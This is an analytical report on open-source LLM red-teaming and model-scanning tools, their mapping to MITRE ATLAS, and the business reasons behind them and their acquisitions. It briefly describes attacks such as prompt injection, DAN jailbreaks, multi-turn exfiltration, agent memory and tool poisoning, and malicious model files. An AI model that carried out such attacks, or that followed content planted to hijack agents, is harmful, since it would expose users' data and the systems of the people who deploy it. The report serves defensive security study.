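Outsiders have supplied some ATLAS labels for garak. AdversaryPilot, a program that imports garak's results, maps 27 of garak's more than 190 probes to ATLAS techniques. It assigns garak's DAN probes, which use a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, to LLM Prompt Injection. ATLAS's separate LLM Jailbreak technique seems a closer match.

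MITRE places LLM Prompt Injection under Execution but LLM Jailbreak under Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Two companies could therefore run the same garak probe, get the same replies and report the weakness in different columns of the matrix if one labels it prompt injection and the other labels it a jailbreak.

PyRIT is less suited to fixed labels because its users choose their own objectives and combine its components themselves. A gradual multi-turn attack on the bank's assistant would belong under Exfiltration if it aimed to extract another customer's transactions, but under Impact if it aimed to make the assistant delete records. A team that wants ATLAS labels in its PyRIT results would do better to label the objectives than the attack methods.

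Labels also need updating because MITRE has renamed both tactics and techniques. Promptfoo still accepts an older name for AI Attack Staging so that existing configurations keep working. Promptfoo's list of example techniques includes "Poison Training Data", which MITRE now calls Training Data Poisoning. The technique's number is unchanged, so readers can still identify it in a report that gives the number.

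### Microsoft, Counterfit and Arsenal

Of the five tools' makers, Microsoft has contributed to ATLAS the longest. In 2020, it worked with MITRE on the catalogue's predecessor, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. One early case study came from Microsoft's red team, which attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. CyberDefenders describes how the team sent the model enough requests to build a working copy, used the copy to find inputs the model mishandled, and got the real model to approve requests it should have rejected.

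In November 2023, three months before Microsoft released PyRIT, MITRE (2023) announced additions to ATLAS on generative AI that it had developed with Microsoft. The new case studies included PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered a language model to give false facts and uploaded it to a public hub. Another described a prompt injection that exposed a secret key belonging to MathGPT, an application that answered mathematics questions. MITRE credits users and security researchers with discovering the incidents and does not mention an attack toolkit.

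Microsoft's free tool Counterfit became part of the software around ATLAS in early 2023, when MITRE released a plugin called Arsenal. The plugin added working versions of ATLAS techniques to CALDERA, MITRE's program for imitating attackers so that defenders can practise, and used Counterfit as its library of attacks. MITRE released a companion plugin, Almanac, at about the same time.

Counterfit helped people carry out techniques that ATLAS already described. This is a more substantial connection than a label, because a defender could go from a catalogue entry to a practice attack. But Counterfit was built for older kinds of machine learning, and MITRE has since started on newer exercises. Cunningham and Dotter describe code for practising prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to release the code publicly and connect it to CALDERA.

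### Contributions from other vendors

HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI models, joined MITRE's Secure AI project in 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) credits HiddenLayer's researchers with an example of malware hidden in the weights of an image-recognition model. The research concerns a problem close to those HiddenLayer's products address, but it did not depend on a free tool.

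Not all of the project's 15 participants were security vendors. Standard Chartered, a bank, helped identify the risk that attackers could remove safety training from a model whose weights they can change. Verizon contributed examples of jailbreaking, and Intel emphasised logging as a defence. Some participants had financial ties to others. HiddenLayer lists the venture funds of Microsoft and Booz Allen Hamilton among its investors, and both companies took part in the same phase of the project.

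Trend Micro's case study describes how an attacker could replace an AI model with a poisoned version in a container registry, an online store for packaged software. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 registries exposed to the internet, 70 percent of which allowed outsiders to upload files. Many systems were therefore open to such an attack, but the counts don't show whether any were attacked this way. The company's announcement says the case is based on a real attack but also presents it as an account of what a compromise could do, so it's hard to tell which steps a real attacker took. The announcement also promotes Trend Micro's risk-management platform.

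Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, has had a more direct effect on the categories. MITRE's September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, and MITRE says it worked with Zenity to develop the ones about agents. These include poisoning an agent's memory and using an agent's tools to send data out.

Zenity says that it also contributed to five techniques in the first update of 2026:

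| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| AI Service API | Uses an AI service to hide communication with a compromised system | Command and Control |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Gets an agent to retrieve passwords or keys through its tools | Credential Access |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Plants content that an agent will later read | Persistence |
| AI Agent Clickbait | Designs a web page that lures a browsing agent into a harmful action | Execution |
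| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Gets an agent to delete data | Impact |

All five were still in the July 2026 release. SesameOp, a backdoor that communicated through an OpenAI service, inspired the AI Service API entry. Zenity also contributed to the SesameOp case study, using research that was already public. A company can therefore shape an entry without having discovered the attack.

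In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter thanked 16 companies for their work on the latest phase of Secure AI. That phase helped develop, update and expand the ATLAS matrix through more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Five of the companies are banks. Microsoft is the only one that makes any of the five tools. NVIDIA, Trail of Bits, Protect AI and Promptfoo are not on the list, and neither are Palo Alto Networks, which agreed to buy Protect AI, and OpenAI, which agreed to buy Promptfoo.

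The list leaves out some ATLAS contributors. Zenity, for example, is missing, although MITRE credits the company elsewhere. Cunningham and Dotter also don't specify which company supplied which entry, so the list can't be used to measure Microsoft's share of the work.

### Where tools appear in the entries

ATLAS discusses free attack software as something an attacker might use. Its entry on Adversarial AI Attack Implementations warns that attackers can misuse research libraries, and names CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and FoolBox. All three come from earlier research on machine learning. The entry does not mention garak, PyRIT or promptfoo, which could serve the same purpose against language models.

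One MITRE ATLAS case study records a failure by the free scanner PickleScan. The case study is based on research by the security company ReversingLabs, which found models on Hugging Face that would give an attacker control of a victim's computer. PickleScan had not flagged them, probably because the files used unusual packaging, according to ReversingLabs. PromptRiskDB reproduces the case study in *Malicious Models on Hugging Face*.

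A tool and ATLAS can also cover the same weakness without any visible connection. In 2024, MITRE added a technique called Publish Hallucinated Entities, in which an attacker creates a real version of something a language model made up, such as a software package. Garak tests whether models recommend packages that don't exist. Colter and colleagues attribute the new technique to their research on case studies and do not mention garak.

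Someone who used PyRIT or garak to break into a realistic system could still write up the attack for ATLAS, since MITRE accepts red-team demonstrations. They would have to explain the route from first access to harm, because a log of prompts and grades doesn't show it. In its accounts of the 2024 and 2026 additions, MITRE credits companies and describes incidents but doesn't credit any of the five tools.

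### From a garak run to a public record

The clearest example of a free tool contributing to shared knowledge is garak's integration with AVID. *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, by Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar, demonstrates the integration with GPT-2. The user first runs garak's encoding probes, which check whether a model will decode and repeat harmful text, then runs garak again with an option that converts the first run's report file into AVID's format.

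When the announcement was published, users had to submit the result through a web form, but it promised command-line submission later. garak's *Reporting hits* still directs users to the form for manual reports and offers a program that builds reports automatically. The program saves typing, but someone must still decide whether a finding is worth sharing.

Cooperation between the two projects helped link garak to AVID. Derczynski, who created garak, wrote the announcement with two members of the AVID project. Garak's probes also already included AVID's categories, so the conversion didn't require a new mapping for every result.

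According to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, AVID's 2026 rebuild added 277 reports from garak, Inspect AI (an evaluation framework), jailbreak scans by 0DIN, published software vulnerabilities, and outside researchers. Majumdar does not say how many came from garak, and the number could be far below 277. Several of his examples are ordinary software flaws that garak's prompts are not designed to find, such as a way around the access controls in an application called Lunary.

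Before the rebuild, AVID distinguished *reports*, which contain evidence of a failure, from *vulnerabilities*. It now keeps all new submissions as reports because experts have not agreed on what counts as a vulnerability in AI. A garak result in AVID is therefore evidence that someone has submitted, and the database has not confirmed that it shows a weakness.

This caution applies to garak's results, because grading errors like those Fujitsu's researchers found would carry over into any report a program builds from the results. Readers would need the original replies, and preferably a second grader's verdicts, to know whether a reported failure was real.

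AVID has also narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, including language models, agents and the software that developers use to build them. Users can now classify the same report with AVID's own taxonomy, ATLAS techniques, severity scores or a scheme of their own. A company could then compare a garak finding with a software flaw under one scheme, even if the people who reported them used different schemes.

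AVID's software can also import ATLAS case studies. Turning AVID reports into ATLAS case studies would take more human work. A garak report might show that a model repeated encoded text in many attempts, but an ATLAS case study needs a target, an attacker's goal and a sequence of steps. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing portal, which opened in September 2024, doesn't suit garak results either, because it is for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised data on incidents that have happened to working systems.

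### OWASP and other lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. The list is much shorter than ATLAS and describes broad problems rather than attackers' methods. CyberDefenders recommends using ATLAS for techniques and real cases, and using OWASP's list and the work of NIST, the US standards agency, for vocabulary and a view of the risks.

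Promptfoo also has presets for OWASP and NIST, which users can combine with the ATLAS preset in one configuration. If the bank did this, a single prompt-injection test could count towards all three frameworks. The combined report would look more thorough than a report on one framework, but the overlapping tests would add no new evidence. Broad categories also make full coverage easier to claim, since one test can count as covering a risk that takes many forms.

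### A shared vocabulary for buyers and sellers

Labelling tests is meant to keep security teams, developers and managers from describing the same attack in different words. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook risks or reduce security to a checkbox exercise. At the bank, a tester could report a weakness under its ATLAS number, and the security team could look up related cases and defences without knowing which toolkit found the weakness.

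Labels can also encourage the checkbox exercise they are meant to prevent. MITRE has seen a related problem with ATT&CK, which companies have used for longer than ATLAS. A summary published with Sundar's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) describes a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques could hide gaps in how defenders had implemented their protections. An ATLAS preset has the same problem, because a tick beside Exfiltration may represent five weak prompts or 500 attacks tailored to the application.

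Vendors have a commercial incentive to be generous when mapping their tools to ATLAS. Zenity writes that security leaders increasingly ask whether a vendor maps its detections to ATLAS, and calls alignment with such frameworks "a procurement signal". In the same article, Zenity asks readers to book a demonstration of its product. If buyers reward coverage, a vendor that leaves a tactic blank may look worse than a rival that fills it with a poorly matched test. Promptfoo therefore deserves credit for marking AI Model Access as a gap, even though it maps Resource Development too generously.

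Vendors that help write the catalogue have a further advantage, because they can influence which threats it covers. Zenity contributed techniques for attacks on agents, and it tells buyers to look for products that give visibility into agents' behaviour, which is what it sells. This influence can matter even if the techniques are real. Companies have a reason to document threats that their products address, so threats that nobody sells protection against may take longer to be added.

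MITRE's requirement for evidence limits vendors' influence on ATLAS, as does the participation of banks and other customers, who gain little from exaggerating threats. The maturity labels also let buyers distinguish attacks that have happened from those researchers have only shown to be possible. But MITRE does not publish a breakdown of entries by contributor and maturity, which would let outsiders check whether techniques from vendors are less likely than others to appear in real incidents.

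## How free tools lead to paid products

A free tool can bring in customers if people who try it later need something that only a paid product offers. Marketers call this path a *funnel*, because many people enter at the free end and few come out as buyers. Only some of the five tools have an obvious funnel:

| Tool | What is free | What the maker sells | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | The scanner | Guardian | Guardian builds on ModelScan |
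| promptfoo | The toolkit, with a monthly limit on attacks | Enterprise and On-Premise plans | Paid plans add capacity, management features and isolation |
| PyRIT | The toolkit | AI Red Teaming Agent, a cloud service | The service runs PyRIT's attacks |
| garak | The toolkit | No evident paid edition | NVIDIA uses garak alongside its other AI software |
| Fickling | The scanner | Expert security reviews | The tool advertises the experts |

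### ModelScan and Guardian

A company that uses ModelScan has to decide when to scan and what to do about a warning. Guardian, which Protect AI launched in January 2024, automates both decisions. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* describes it as an intermediary between a company and sites such as Hugging Face. Guardian scans a model before the download and blocks it if there is a problem. The company can also set rules about a model's origin, format and licence, and a dashboard shows security staff which public models their colleagues use.

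Most of these features help a large organisation manage its staff, so a lone developer has little use for them. But Guardian also detects malicious code in 17 model formats, compared with nine for Protect AI's open-source tools, according to the company's *Stay Secure Without Disrupting AI Innovation*. Help Net Security's *Protect AI Guardian scans ML models* also mentions a proprietary scanner for Keras Lambda layers, whose code ModelScan users have to inspect themselves.

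ModelScan also helped to publicise Guardian. On the day Guardian launched, Protect AI published the results of scanning Hugging Face with ModelScan. Axios reported that 3,354 models contained malicious code, although the scan had shown only that they could run code. The publicity therefore made the danger, and the need for Guardian, look greater than the evidence justified.

### Promptfoo's free and paid plans

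Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists three plans:

| Plan | Price | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Free | All quality-testing features, vulnerability scanning, 10,000 red-team probes a month |
| Enterprise | By quote | Higher limits, continuous monitoring, shared dashboards, access controls, priority support |
| On-Premise | By quote | Enterprise features on the customer's own infrastructure, with complete data isolation |

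In Promptfoo, a "probe" is a single request to the system under test. Suppose the bank chooses 20 plugins with five tests each, and also runs every test through a five-turn jailbreak strategy. One run needs up to 600 probes, so the free allowance covers 16 full runs a month. The bank could test every release of its assistant for free, but probably not every code change.

Promptfoo attributes the limit to the cost of running the language models that write and grade the attacks. This can't be the whole reason, because probes counted towards the limit even when users ran the models on their own computers, according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, as published in January 2026. The limit also separates occasional users from heavy ones, who are more likely to have a budget.

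The free toolkit runs only partly on the user's machine. Ordinary quality tests run there, and Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* explains that requests go straight from the user's machine to the chosen model provider. Red teaming is more complicated. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* divides it into three steps:

- *Sending attacks to the target* always happens from the user's machine.
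- *Writing the attacks* happens on Promptfoo's servers unless the user has an OpenAI key or login, or configures another model. The servers receive the application's purpose and the user's email address.
- *Grading the replies* follows the same rule. The servers receive each attack, the target's reply and the grading criteria.

Some tests need Promptfoo's servers even if the user has a key. These include the tests for harmful content, bias, financial advice, indirect prompt injection and *broken object-level authorisation*, a flaw that lets one user access another user's records. At least nine attack strategies also need the servers, including five of the jailbreak strategies.

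This list includes the test the bank most needs, which checks whether a customer can see someone else's transactions. If the bank's rules forbid sending the assistant's replies to an outside company, it would have to either write its own version of the test or buy the On-Premise plan, which runs every plugin inside the customer's network. Promptfoo warns that the free edition's setting for turning off remote generation does not guarantee isolation. A bank or hospital may therefore buy a paid plan because of privacy rules long before it reaches 10,000 probes.

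### PyRIT in Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft offers PyRIT's attacks through its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service in the Foundry platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced its public preview on 4 April. Microsoft charges customers for using the Risk and Safety Evaluations that grade the replies, at the rates on its Azure price list.

The agent was still in preview that November, when Microsoft (2025) extended it from models and chat applications to AI agents that use tools. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation still listed it as a preview, with no service guarantee and not recommended for production use. It has therefore probably earned Microsoft little directly.

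The service supplies what a PyRIT user would otherwise have to find or build, including attack objectives for each kind of harm, graders, a no-code interface, and a language model that Microsoft has fine-tuned to act as the attacker. The attacker model may be the most valuable addition, because ordinary commercial models often refuse to write attacks. To test agents, the service simulates Azure tools such as databases and password stores, fills them with invented secrets, and checks whether the agent leaks any.

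In other respects PyRIT, the free toolkit, does more. According to the June 2026 documentation, the AI Red Teaming Agent handled only text and offered a fixed set of 24 attack strategies. PyRIT users can also attack with images and documents and write their own strategies. PyRIT's free graphical interface also competes with one of the paid service's conveniences.

This makes commercial sense if Microsoft mainly wants to sell Azure. A customer who tests an agent in Foundry probably also builds and runs it there, and running it could cost far more than testing it. Even if PyRIT brings in no customers itself, it can help sell Azure because Microsoft can build its tested attack software into Foundry.

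### garak and Fickling

NVIDIA does not appear to sell a version of garak. According to the tool's website, the project aims to lift "the LLM security poverty line", and Derczynski and colleagues expect NVIDIA to keep supporting it. The closest link to another NVIDIA product is with NeMo Guardrails, software that restricts what a language model may do. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, notes that NVIDIA uses garak in the NeMo Guardrails documentation to look for vulnerabilities. NVIDIA may also benefit indirectly, since companies that feel able to deploy more AI need more chips.

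Other companies can use garak to support their own products. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial on Red Hat's developer site, shows readers how to scan a model on hardware they already own. Red Hat files the tutorial under Red Hat AI, its commercial AI platform. This is an example of a named vendor offering garak to its customers, but it does little to support the garak website's remark about successful products built on garak, because a tutorial is much weaker evidence than a product that contains the tool.

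Fickling has no evident paid edition either, and mainly advertises Trail of Bits' experts. A user who accepts their offer of help with a doubtful import might become a client. The company would gain little by weakening the free scanner, because that would make it a worse advertisement.

### Protect AI after the sale

When it announced the purchase of Protect AI on 28 April, Palo Alto Networks (2025) said the deal would complete Prisma AIRS, an AI security platform it launched the same day. It expected Protect AI's founders and employees to join the company. After the deal closed on 22 July, Palo Alto Networks (2025) described Protect AI's technology and experts as a cornerstone of the platform, which combines model scanning with red teaming and protection for running applications. Ian Swanson, Protect AI's chief executive, became vice president of product for Prisma AIRS.

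Neither announcement gives a price. Zacks' *PANW's AI Threat Defense Expands*, an article from an investment research firm, puts it at $700 million.

The announcements also don't mention ModelScan or make any promise about Protect AI's open-source projects. ModelScan has kept its open-source licence, and its download page still recommends Guardian. Development looks slow, however. ModelScan was at version 0.8.5 in June 2025, a month before the deal closed, and had reached only 0.8.8 when researchers tested it for a study published in November 2026. Its totals on the PickleBall files had not changed since 2025.

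This is consistent with an owner that maintains a free tool without investing much in it. It doesn't show that the sale caused the slow pace, since Protect AI may already have moved its effort to Guardian. A proper comparison would need ModelScan's release dates, open issues and active maintainers for the year before and the year after the sale, but only scattered figures are public.

### Promptfoo after the sale

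OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026. A notice dated 16 March on the Promptfoo project's front page said the company had joined OpenAI, so the deal probably closed within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed.

The best available clue to the price is Promptfoo's valuation eight months earlier. TechCrunch reported (in an article reprinted by BusinessGhana) that the company had raised $23 million and was valued at $86 million after its July 2025 funding round, citing PitchBook, a database of private investments. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives the same valuation, and Sacra puts it at about $85.5 million. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* also cites PitchBook but reports $22 million raised and a valuation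 of $119 million. More sources support the lower valuation, but OpenAI may have paid much more or less than either figure.

Public records allow a rough comparison of the open-source project before and after the sale:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT (January 2025) | MIT (November 2026) |
| Release | 0.103.14 (24 January 2025) | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) |
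| Changes to the code | About 230 a month (average from 2023 to April 2026) | About 490 a month (autumn 2026) |
| Contributors | 248 (March 2026) | 322 (November 2026) |
| Open issues | 63 (May 2024) | Not available |

The earlier licence and release come from a Promptfoo package listing, and the later ones from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). The Next Web reported the earlier number of contributors, and Ecosyste.ms reported the number of open issues. The earlier rate of change is the 8,187 recorded changes Promptfoo displayed in April 2026, divided by the project's age of roughly three years.

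OpenAI has therefore kept the licence, and work on the project has continued. The table probably overstates any increase in activity, because the three-year average includes the early period when Webster worked on the tool alone. The two rates also measure slightly different things, since one merged pull request can contain several commits. The count of open issues is too old to show whether users now wait longer for fixes, and two release dates are too few to show how often releases appear.

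It is also unclear who works on the free project. Promptfoo co-founder Michael D'Angelo appears to have written some of the changes in release 0.118.3, according to the release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of promptfoo*. After the sale, D'Angelo said the team would maintain the free project and build testing features for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Webster and D'Angelo said the team had 23 people, so the same engineers could have to divide their time between the two jobs.

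Since the sale, Promptfoo's free tools can also lead users to OpenAI's paid products. Promptfoo still advertised its own Enterprise and On-Premise plans in September 2026. OpenAI also offers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming, which it recommends to enterprises that need more coordination, review and reporting than a local tool provides. Frontier may be the most valuable product for free users to move on to. One developer's free tests may lead to a company buying the whole platform, with security testing included.

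### Whether free users become customers

No vendor has published what share of its paying customers started with its free tool, and none of the customers named in the vendors' announcements describes doing so.

Microsoft's launch post quotes a manager at the consultancy Accenture, which was "looking into" the AI Red Teaming Agent. In November 2025, Microsoft quoted a senior vice president at Blue Yonder, a software company that used the service to find risks before releasing products. Neither person mentions having first used PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit. Palo Alto Networks names the government contractor Leidos as an early adopter of Protect AI. Leidos was also a strategic partner of both companies, and its executive does not mention ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner.

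Promptfoo offers the strongest circumstantial evidence that a free tool can lead to a paid product, because its users came before its paid version. Insight Partners' *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025) reports that 25,000 engineers already used the tool when the company launched in July 2024, including some at Shopify, Amazon and Anthropic. Promptfoo introduced its paid version at about the same time, for organisations that needed more features, support and scale. Insight Partners had invested in Promptfoo, so it had an interest in the company's success.

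Sacra concludes that the free edition is Promptfoo's main way of winning customers. In its account, a team tries the tool for free, builds it into its work and later needs shared dashboards, access controls or compliance records. By then, according to Sacra, the team needs little persuading from sales staff. This is a plausible description of how the plans fit together, but Sacra does not say how many customers followed this path.

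The available user figures don't show what share of free users become paying customers. Promptfoo had at least 30 Fortune 500 companies on its platform in July 2025, but dividing that number by its 125,000 free users wouldn't give this share, because a single company may employ hundreds of those users. In *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*, founders Webster and D'Angelo also count more than 40 Fortune 500 companies that ran promptfoo in their automated build systems. The extra companies may have used the free tool this way without buying anything, or the founders may have counted the same customers in two ways.

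A vendor could test whether its free tool leads to sales by comparing the date each customer first used the tool with the date a salesperson first contacted them, then counting the customers who used the tool before any sales contact. Knowing that most customers used the free tool would not be enough, because a company that buys Promptfoo Enterprise after a sales call would probably have its developers install the command-line tool afterwards. Promptfoo may have been able to compare these dates internally, since some of its free features send the user's email address to its servers.

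### Other reasons to give a tool away

A large number of free users can raise a start-up's value before many of them pay. Promptfoo's free tool helped it attract investors. In Insight Partners' *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), the investor Ganesh Bell lists open-source adoption as one of three strengths that put the company in a good position, along with technical depth and progress with large companies.

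Free tools also bring in outside help. In the 2024 announcement of Promptfoo's first funding, Webster called outside contributors a driving force behind the project. At the time of the sale, the project had at least 248 contributors and the company had 23 staff, so about nine in ten contributors were not current employees, though employees may still have written most of the code. Sacra adds that users encounter new kinds of attack sooner than a small research team could, which gives the company ideas for tests it can offer to everyone. Similarly, according to Axios, Protect AI intended to use reports from its bug bounty programme, huntr, to decide what its paid scanner, Guardian, should look for.

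Reputation and recruitment explain more of why NVIDIA, Microsoft and Trail of Bits release free tools. NVIDIA and Microsoft don't need a scanner's users to become subscribers, but both benefit if security researchers respect their teams and want to work with them. Trail of Bits, a consultancy, depends on such respect for its income. Recruitment may also have influenced both acquisitions. Palo Alto Networks stressed Protect AI's experts as well as its products, and an OpenAI executive praised Promptfoo's engineering expertise. But OpenAI would have had less reason to keep selling Promptfoo's plans and updating its toolkit if it had wanted only the staff.

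Demand for complete platforms may best explain the acquisitions. In Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026), Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, argues that large companies now require red teaming and monitoring before they give agents access to working systems. A platform without these features takes longer to sell or doesn't sell, so its owner has to build or buy them. On this view, OpenAI needed a testing product for Frontier, and promptfoo's popularity mainly helped it choose which one.

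Other deals support this explanation. Agent Security Index lists six commercial red-teaming platforms. Acquisitions of three of them have been announced since November 2025: SPLX by Zscaler, Enkrypt AI by Anaconda and Dreadnode by CrowdStrike. None of the three makes any of the ten open-source tools in the same comparison. Buyers evidently want AI security companies, even those without a free tool as popular as promptfoo.

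Palo Alto Networks also emphasises the platform in its own account of the deal. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told investors that the purchase had helped start conversations about AI security, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*. Those conversations would be with customers of Palo Alto Networks, which serves tens of thousands of organisations. Most of them had probably never installed ModelScan.

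The funnel and platform explanations can both be true. A popular free tool can make a start-up large enough to attract a buyer, which then uses its own sales force to reach customers. The balance between the two matters to users, because the owner has a strong reason to keep the tool good if free users are the main source of customers. If most customers come through a platform's sales force, the owner could neglect the free tool without losing much business.

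### Whether makers hold back the free versions

Guardian is the clearest case of a paid scanner that detects more than the free one. Protect AI advertises that Guardian covers 17 formats, compared with nine for the free ModelScan. But someone who reads only a clean ModelScan result may not know that the same company sells a scanner that might have found a problem.

A vendor could argue that this arrangement improves security, because attackers can't test their files as easily against a scanner that only customers have. The argument is weaker for Guardian, because Hugging Face runs it on public uploads and displays the verdicts. An attacker could upload a test file and see the result, although this leaves a public trace and takes longer than scanning locally.

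If an outside developer offers code that lets ModelScan read a format that only Guardian covers, accepting it would help users but weaken a selling point for Guardian. There is no public evidence that Protect AI or Palo Alto Networks has refused such a contribution. A record of which proposed changes ModelScan's maintainers accepted and rejected would be better evidence on this than the feature table.

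Promptfoo is a more mixed case. It says the Community plan includes all the core features for local testing and vulnerability scanning, and Sacra agrees that the plan is more than a stripped-down demo. But Promptfoo's feature comparison lists "basic vulnerability scanning" and "advanced vulnerability detection" separately without explaining the difference, which suggests that paying customers get better detection. Still, the company released ModelAudit as a separate open-source project in March 2026, when it could have reserved the scanner for paying customers.

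A company can also restrict a free tool without removing features. Some of promptfoo's tests are free to use but run only on the company's servers, so outsiders can't run them independently or inspect the models that write the attacks. The MIT licence lets anyone copy promptfoo's published code and develop it under another name, but it doesn't entitle them to use the hosted service. A copy would therefore lose many of the tests unless its developers rebuilt them.

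### A testing tool owned by an AI developer

Promptfoo's users include teams that test models from OpenAI's competitors, and the company's website listed Anthropic and Google among them. Sacra warns that companies using models from several suppliers may now see the tool as biased towards OpenAI. Sacra expects the tool to keep working with other models, but thinks purchasing departments may prefer a vendor without an apparent conflict of interest.

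Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, have answered part of this concern by promising that the tool would continue to support many providers and models. D'Angelo repeated the promise in a LinkedIn post that CRN quotes, and added that the project would keep accepting outside contributions. OpenAI also committed to continuing the open-source project. The record so far is consistent with these promises. In October 2026, Promptfoo's instructions for choosing a different grader still used an Anthropic model as the example.

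These promises cover the use of promptfoo with rival models, but not whether it tests all models equally hard. OpenAI could gain if the attacks worked slightly better against competitors' models or if the grader judged those models' replies more strictly. Such a bias could also arise by accident, for example if OpenAI's engineers trained their models on promptfoo's attacks before anyone else saw them. There is no published evidence of deliberate or accidental bias.

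Open-source code offers some protection because outsiders can read the toolkit's attacks and grading rules and notice suspicious changes, though they can't do this for the attacks and grades that Promptfoo's servers produce. The safest way to compare two suppliers' models would be to use the same saved prompts for both and a grader from a third company, with a person checking a sample of the grades.

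A more immediate concern is that test data can reach OpenAI. By default, a user without an OpenAI key or login sends the target's replies to Promptfoo's servers, which now belong to a part of OpenAI. With an OpenAI key, the replies go to OpenAI's models for grading. A rival laboratory that tested an unreleased model either way would reveal the model's behaviour to a competitor. It could avoid this by grading the replies with its own model and skipping every test that requires Promptfoo's servers, but it would lose many of promptfoo's attacks.

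After Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI, all three of the best-known attack toolkits belong to companies that develop language models. Microsoft and NVIDIA own the other two. Buyers who want a neutral tool still have alternatives. Agent Security Index lists Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Giskard, from a testing company. Sacra also suggests Protect AI and SPLX as neutral alternatives, but larger security companies had bought or agreed to buy both before OpenAI announced its deal for Promptfoo. Those companies don't compete with OpenAI to build the leading models, but they sell protection that a customer might buy after a worrying test result.
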